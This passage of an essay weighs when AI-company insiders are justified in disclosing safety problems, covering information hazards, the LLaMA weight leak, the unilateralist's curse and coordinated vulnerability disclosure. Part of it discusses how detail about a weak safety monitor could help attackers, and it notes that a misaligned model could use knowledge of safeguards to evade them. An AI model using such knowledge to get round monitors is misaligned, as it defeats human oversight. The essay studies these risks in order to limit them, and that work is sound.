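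| Bok | Justified if she is fair about who decided what | Justified, and the company can easily answer the charge | Easier to justify as dissent than as an accusation |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | A duty, because the environment is her responsibility | A duty to get her own statement corrected | A duty to report the result internally, but going public is less clear |
| Delmas, adapted | Justified if she leaves out how the break-in worked | Justified if the public relies on the promise | Justified if people ought to debate the loss of oversight and she leaves out the method |

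All five accounts support some disclosure of the hidden incident, but the engineer could tell the supplier instead of a newspaper. The supplier can check its systems and warn the hospitals, so telling it would prevent most of the harm while breaking as little of her promise as possible.

The accounts disagree most clearly about the broken commitment. De George's first condition probably fails because nobody has been hurt, but on Davis's account the employee's own words are deceiving the public. Davis has the better argument here. The company made its promise so that people would trust it, and lawmakers may have held back from regulating partly because of such promises. An employee's private agreement to keep secrets is a weak reason to help her employer hide a broken promise. She needs to reveal only the four days and the false announcement, not how the model works.

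The new method is the hardest case. De George, Davis and Bok mostly look for a danger or a wrong, and a company acting reasonably may have caused neither. Delmas's view is more favourable to the researcher, because it would also allow the disclosure of policies that the public ought to know about and deliberate on. Even then, the researcher should disclose only the fall from 90% to 60%, which the public can debate without a description of the method. If the company has promised to publish its monitoring results next month, the researcher should probably wait, unless the company plans to release the model first.

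### Who gets to decide for the public

An employee can have the facts right and still have no authority to release them. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who studies state secrecy, makes this objection to people who leak government documents. As Kumar and Santoro summarise him, nobody elected or appointed these people, and if they stay anonymous, citizens can't examine their motives. Leaks also damage the trust that any organisation needs. A leaker usually has only some of the relevant information, so she may not know why the decision-makers wanted secrecy.

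Kumar and Santoro reply that someone who reveals wrongdoing gives citizens evidence and lets them judge it, so she doesn't take the decision away from them. They add that everyone makes choices with incomplete information, so if this were enough to forbid disclosure, nobody could ever blow the whistle. That is a good answer to a complete ban, but Sagar's warning still matters in practice at an AI company, where a researcher may not know that managers have already told a regulator or that a repair is nearly finished. She can often find out by asking before she contacts anyone outside.

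Sagar doesn't want to abolish unauthorised disclosure either. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), he concludes that officials, judges and lawmakers can't be trusted to police state secrecy, so society has to rely on individuals. One of his reasons is that a new government may keep its predecessor's abuses secret, because exposing them would bring closer oversight of its own work. AI companies might have a similar reason to stay quiet about a rival's accident if publicity would lead to rules for all of them.

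Delmas calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" because leakers break the state's secrecy rules to challenge how it uses power. She thinks the ban on leaking has particular weight in a democracy because elected representatives made it. She would still justify a leak if the state is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate, and if the leaker takes serious precautions against harm and has tried lawful routes, unless those would be useless. She compares such leaks to civil disobedience, which can inform the public and make government more legitimate.

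Her main reason for caution applies only partly to AI companies, because unelected executives decide what a company keeps secret. A company could answer that elected lawmakers wrote the laws on contracts and trade secrets, and that California's lawmakers also chose whom AI staff may safely tell. An employee who goes to a newspaper bypasses that choice. But lawmakers who protect some disclosures haven't necessarily decided that all others are wrong, and they may not have foreseen a case like the employee's.

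The company's claim to decide what stays secret is also weak when the risk falls on outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes a common objection to corporate lobbying. Campaign groups can claim to represent their members, who join for political reasons, but people join companies for economic reasons, so a company's political activity may express only the aims of a few owners or executives. The same objection applies to executives who expose the public to a danger and tell nobody. Executives have a much better claim to keep ordinary business secrets, such as next year's products, because the company owns these and outsiders lose little by not knowing them.

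A small group of researchers has no better mandate than the executives, since they are also unelected and may share the same training, friends and fears. But when researchers reveal a danger that executives have hidden, they let other people take part in a decision the executives had kept for themselves. This argument wouldn't justify a researcher sabotaging a training run, because she would be making the decision for everyone.

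A whistleblower also has reason to choose her audience carefully. Regulators and legislators answer to the public in a way that executives and researchers do not, so she should normally warn an official with the power to act before she tells a reporter. The case for going to the press is stronger in a country such as Britain, which has no regulator for frontier AI, or after an official has received the warning and done nothing.

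## How releasing research findings can do harm

Even a justified disclosure can do harm. A researcher who reveals that a new model can break into hospital networks warns the hospitals, but she may also tell criminals which model to use. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

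### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or sometimes just the news that something is possible, because a capable developer can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and a warning can show which ones are promising.

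At an AI company, model weights and training code are data. The press report on Astra's design described the technique only broadly, so it conveyed an idea rather than data. If the method had already been in print for years, the report may only have drawn attention to it, because rivals could learn from it that a leading company had made the method work. The harm also depends on who reads the disclosure. A rival with thousands of engineers may need only the idea, while a lone criminal probably needs working files or instructions.

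Attempts to hide information can backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a company that publicly searches for the source of a leak may confirm to its rivals that the leaked method is real and valuable.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. He doesn't conclude that people should generally publish less. He also warns that restrictions have often served special interests, and that "secrecy breeds corruption". He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives people status and power. Such people have a reason to overestimate the danger of publication, and AI executives also have money at stake.

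### How much detail a warning needs

How much a warning helps attackers depends on how detailed it is. Suppose a company's monitoring software is meant to catch a model that tries to steal passwords, but it often fails in tests. An insider could disclose this in general terms or in detail.

| What the insider discloses | What the public learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The company launched the model after it failed a safety test | Managers accepted a known risk | Almost nothing |
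| The monitor missed 12 of 80 attempts | How large the problem is | The monitor is beatable |
| The kind of attempt that the monitor misses | Why it failed | Where to concentrate |
| Full records of the 12 attempts | Enough for experts to check the claim | A method to copy |

Most readers need only the first two rows and a reason to believe the figure of 12 in 80, but somebody has to see the full records to confirm it. Charnock and colleagues propose that when companies report on their internal models, they give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted outside experts the details in confidence. Companies could also publish some facts after a short delay, or give proportions instead of exact amounts of computing power. An insider could also split a disclosure into a public summary and confidential records, if the law or the company lets her give the records to someone who can check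 them.

Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could use information about safeguards to evade them. A detailed public description of a weak monitor might therefore help later models as well as human attackers.

The harm from a release also depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses "marginal risk" to mean the danger added beyond existing tools, such as a web search or a model that the developer still controls. The same comparison is useful for judging a leak, but it's hard to make. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly hadn't assessed the marginal risk clearly. An insider who has to decide alone, and can't ask what rivals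 or criminals already know, probably has to guess how much danger a leak would add.

### The spread of Meta's LLaMA weights

The best-known uncontrolled release of AI weights happened in 2023. On 24 February Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Users put copies on sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

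The requests couldn't undo the release. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people who already have copies can pass them on directly, even if websites agree to remove theirs. The developer also can't see what anyone does with a copy on a private computer.

It isn't clear that an insider was responsible. A Meta spokesperson said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the result was the worst of both worlds, because most of the public still couldn't easily use the model but any malicious actor who looked for it could.

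In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law. They feared that people would use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment, and criticised Meta for apparently failing to assess these risks. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

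The actual uses they cited were much milder. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca, which they soon took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca may not have resulted from the leak, since university researchers could ask Meta for access.

The March 2023 blog post *The LLaMA is out of the bag* questioned fears of a wave of disinformation. It said that slightly weaker models had been public for years, with no known documented malicious use outside a research study. It argued that false text was already cheap to produce, so making it cheaper would not remove the main obstacle to an influence campaign. A later update acknowledged reports that criminals were experimenting with ChatGPT to write malware.

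The following year, Kapoor and colleagues still found too little research to say how much danger open models added. The LLaMA leak may have done undetected harm, because a fraudster who runs a model at home leaves the developer no record to study.

The benefits are easier to see but hard to attribute to the leak. *Open-Source LLMs*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, noted that most of the open models released over the next few months were built on LLaMA. *Position* (2025), which argues that companies should have to release small versions of their best models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA's descendants to test or improve safety. But this count covers the whole LLaMA family, including later models that Meta itself released openly.

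LLaMA's history is good evidence that a company can't take back leaked weights. It is much weaker evidence of how much damage a leak would do today, because LLaMA was far less capable than the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

A leak was also likely from the start. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, so people could share them easily and without leaving a trace. According to *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, thousands of people had access. If 3,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing the files, there was about a 95% chance that at least one would.

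### The most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a version of this problem in which everyone means well. The curse is that a harmful act tends to happen too often when any one of several people can do it alone.

In one model, several people know the same secret. Each person releases it if they estimate that doing so would do more good than harm. The estimates contain random errors, so some people are too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

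Suppose the release would in fact be harmful, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors. With normally distributed errors, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release is good, and an 84% chance of keeping quiet. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases the secret is:

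1 − 0.84^*N*

The probability is about 58% for five people and 82% for ten, even if nobody in the group is selfish or unusually careless. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines what happens.

One of the historical examples given by Bostrom and colleagues resembles a whistleblowing case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Like many AI insiders, they wanted more public scrutiny, but they published the bomb's mechanism as well as their argument against secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

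A group can reduce the curse by requiring several people to agree before anything is released. If a release can go ahead only when at least three of the ten independently think it is good, the chance of a harmful release falls from 82% to about 20%. An information escrow could enforce this rule.

Someone who can't consult the others able to release a secret can set a higher standard for releasing it herself. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this standard for a case in which the true values of possible releases vary around zero about as much as people's errors in judging them. If two people could act, each should do so only if the value looks at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. She could also imagine a vote among everyone able to release the secret and follow the likely result. Both methods require her to guess who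 else knows.

By the same mathematics, requiring unanimous approval can cause too much secrecy. Suppose five managers must all approve the publication of a safety result, and the benefit of publishing equals one standard deviation of the error in each manager's estimate. Each manager then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication harmful. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%.

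### When fear keeps useful findings secret

In the model, everyone who wants to speak does so. At an AI company, they may expect to lose their jobs and much of their savings if they speak. If the disclosure is good by one standard deviation, each of the ten people has an 84% chance of recognising this. If only one in 20 of those who do is willing to take the risk, each person's chance of speaking is about 4%.

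| Ten people know the secret | Chance of release if one person can decide | Chance if three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful disclosure, no fear | 82% | 20% |
| Good disclosure, no fear | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Harmful disclosure, 95% of the willing are too afraid | 8% | Almost 0% |
| Good disclosure, 95% of the willing are too afraid | 35% | Less than 1% |

When people are not afraid, the rule of three prevents most harmful releases and blocks almost no clearly good ones, because at least three people will nearly always recognise those as good. Fear makes the rule stop nearly all releases, including good disclosures that would still have had a 35% chance of happening without the rule.

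Suppose ten-person groups face 100 such decisions, half about good disclosures and half about equally harmful ones. If members have no fear and each is free to decide, the groups make about 50 good disclosures and 41 harmful ones, a net gain of nine. A rule of three raises the gain to about 40. If members are afraid and there is no rule, the groups make about 17 good disclosures and four harmful ones, a net gain of 13 or 14. Adding the rule of three would reduce that gain to less than one.

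In this example, fear produces a slightly better result than complete freedom, because it suppresses harmful releases more than good ones. But it produces a far worse result than freedom combined with a rule of three. The rule is therefore attractive only if the people involved can safely take part, for example through an escrow they trust.

The rule also depends on people making independent errors. If ten researchers have read the same alarming memo and talked each other into the same view, they may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always share one judgement, the chance of a harmful release is 16%, whether release requires one person's agreement or three. The curse is then weaker, but asking colleagues doesn't help. Someone from another team, with different information, would be better to ask.

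Other people's decision to keep quiet counts against a leak only if they care about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that many of those people had taken part in what the papers revealed. Executives who approved a rushed launch would also be poor judges of whether the public should hear about it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders, in which case Ellsberg might have won.

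The post argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would mostly hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipate this, accepting that such pressures may once have been strong enough that the curse was useful, because it brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They also suspect that successful rebels are easier to remember than failed ones.

 

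Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that later checks often catch errors caused by one person's optimism. A chemist can safely pass on a doubtful drug candidate because it will go through years of trials for side effects. A newspaper's editors can similarly check a leak and remove a dangerous detail, but nobody checks a file that someone posts directly online. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three.

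When insiders have evidence that a company is taking a dangerous risk, fear of speaking up is probably a larger problem than the unilateralist's curse, because contracts and the threat of dismissal give them strong reasons to keep quiet. The curse is a more serious concern for model weights and powerful methods, because a single release can't be reversed.

### Four other costs, and how well the evidence supports them

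A rival may copy a leaked method. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an official report could reveal a new training run early, or push competitors to automate their own research faster. They base this on companies' incentives and don't measure either effect. Developers quickly built on LLaMA's weights after they leaked, but using leaked weights is different from copying a method from a news story.

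Companies can also reduce this risk themselves. Bostrom suggests that a country far ahead of its enemies may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents new ones faster, it may only speed up weapons development on both sides. An AI company that fears a race towards unreadable models could likewise decide not to develop the technique.

Companies may tighten internal secrecy. There is some direct evidence of this: Anthropic withheld model architectures from METR, citing the risk of leaks. But after the LLaMA leak and the senators' letter to Meta, Zuckerberg reaffirmed the company's commitment to open research at a staff meeting, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to Meta's commercial success, so the company may have felt it had lost little.

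Managers may also shut safety teams out of important decisions, though the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI's investigation of the Astra leak ended with the dismissal of three safety researchers, but they deny being the source and the company cites other misconduct. Blaming the person who leaked is also a problem, because if a company's reaction counts against a disclosure, the company can make any disclosure look harmful by threatening to punish innocent colleagues. An insider should still consider what might happen to colleagues, but managers are responsible for their own decisions.

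False alarms may make the public less willing to believe later warnings. The predictions about LLaMA show how this could happen, although they don't show that anyone's trust fell. An insider who reports only a measurement, such as 12 missed attempts out of 80, runs less of this risk.

### Warning the maker first

Computer security researchers have spent about three decades developing coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a way to release dangerous findings. The person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

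Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix each flaw it reports (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. Without a deadline, a maker could keep asking for more time.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began announcing flaws earlier, within about a week of reporting them. Each announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

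There is evidence that this approach works for software. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI flaws, cites research that found companies fixed software flaws much faster because outsiders disclosed them.

Much of this also applies to an outside tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards. The company can usually improve the safeguards, and delaying publication keeps the method from attackers in the meantime. One method may work on several companies' models, so a neutral coordinator could warn all of them, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does for software. Testers also need to know that a company won't punish them for looking, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators.

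A software maker can often correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a model may only make a bad behaviour rarer. If the weights are public, the developer can't make anyone replace an old copy. Waiting ninety days to publish a finding may also be too long if the company plans to launch the model next week.

Warning the maker privately before publishing works much less well when the concern is the maker's own conduct. Executives who have already read a failed test and decided to launch will learn nothing new from the warning, but they may learn who is likely to complain, and an employee is easier to punish than an independent security team. The usual reason to delay publication, that attackers could exploit a software flaw before the maker repairs it, may not apply either. Attackers cannot use the news that a company broke a promise to test its model.

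Publishing the details of a weak safeguard could hurt the public even if the company is entirely to blame for the weakness. Whoever finds it could report it first to a regulator instead of the company, and the regulator could set a deadline for repairs and keep the details private until then.

Early announcement may be the easiest part of Project Zero's disclosure policy to copy. A regulator could publish the name of the company, the date of a serious safety report and the deadline for a response. It could leave out the model's name if only a few people worked on it. The public would then know when a company missed a deadline, without learning how to exploit the problem or who reported it.
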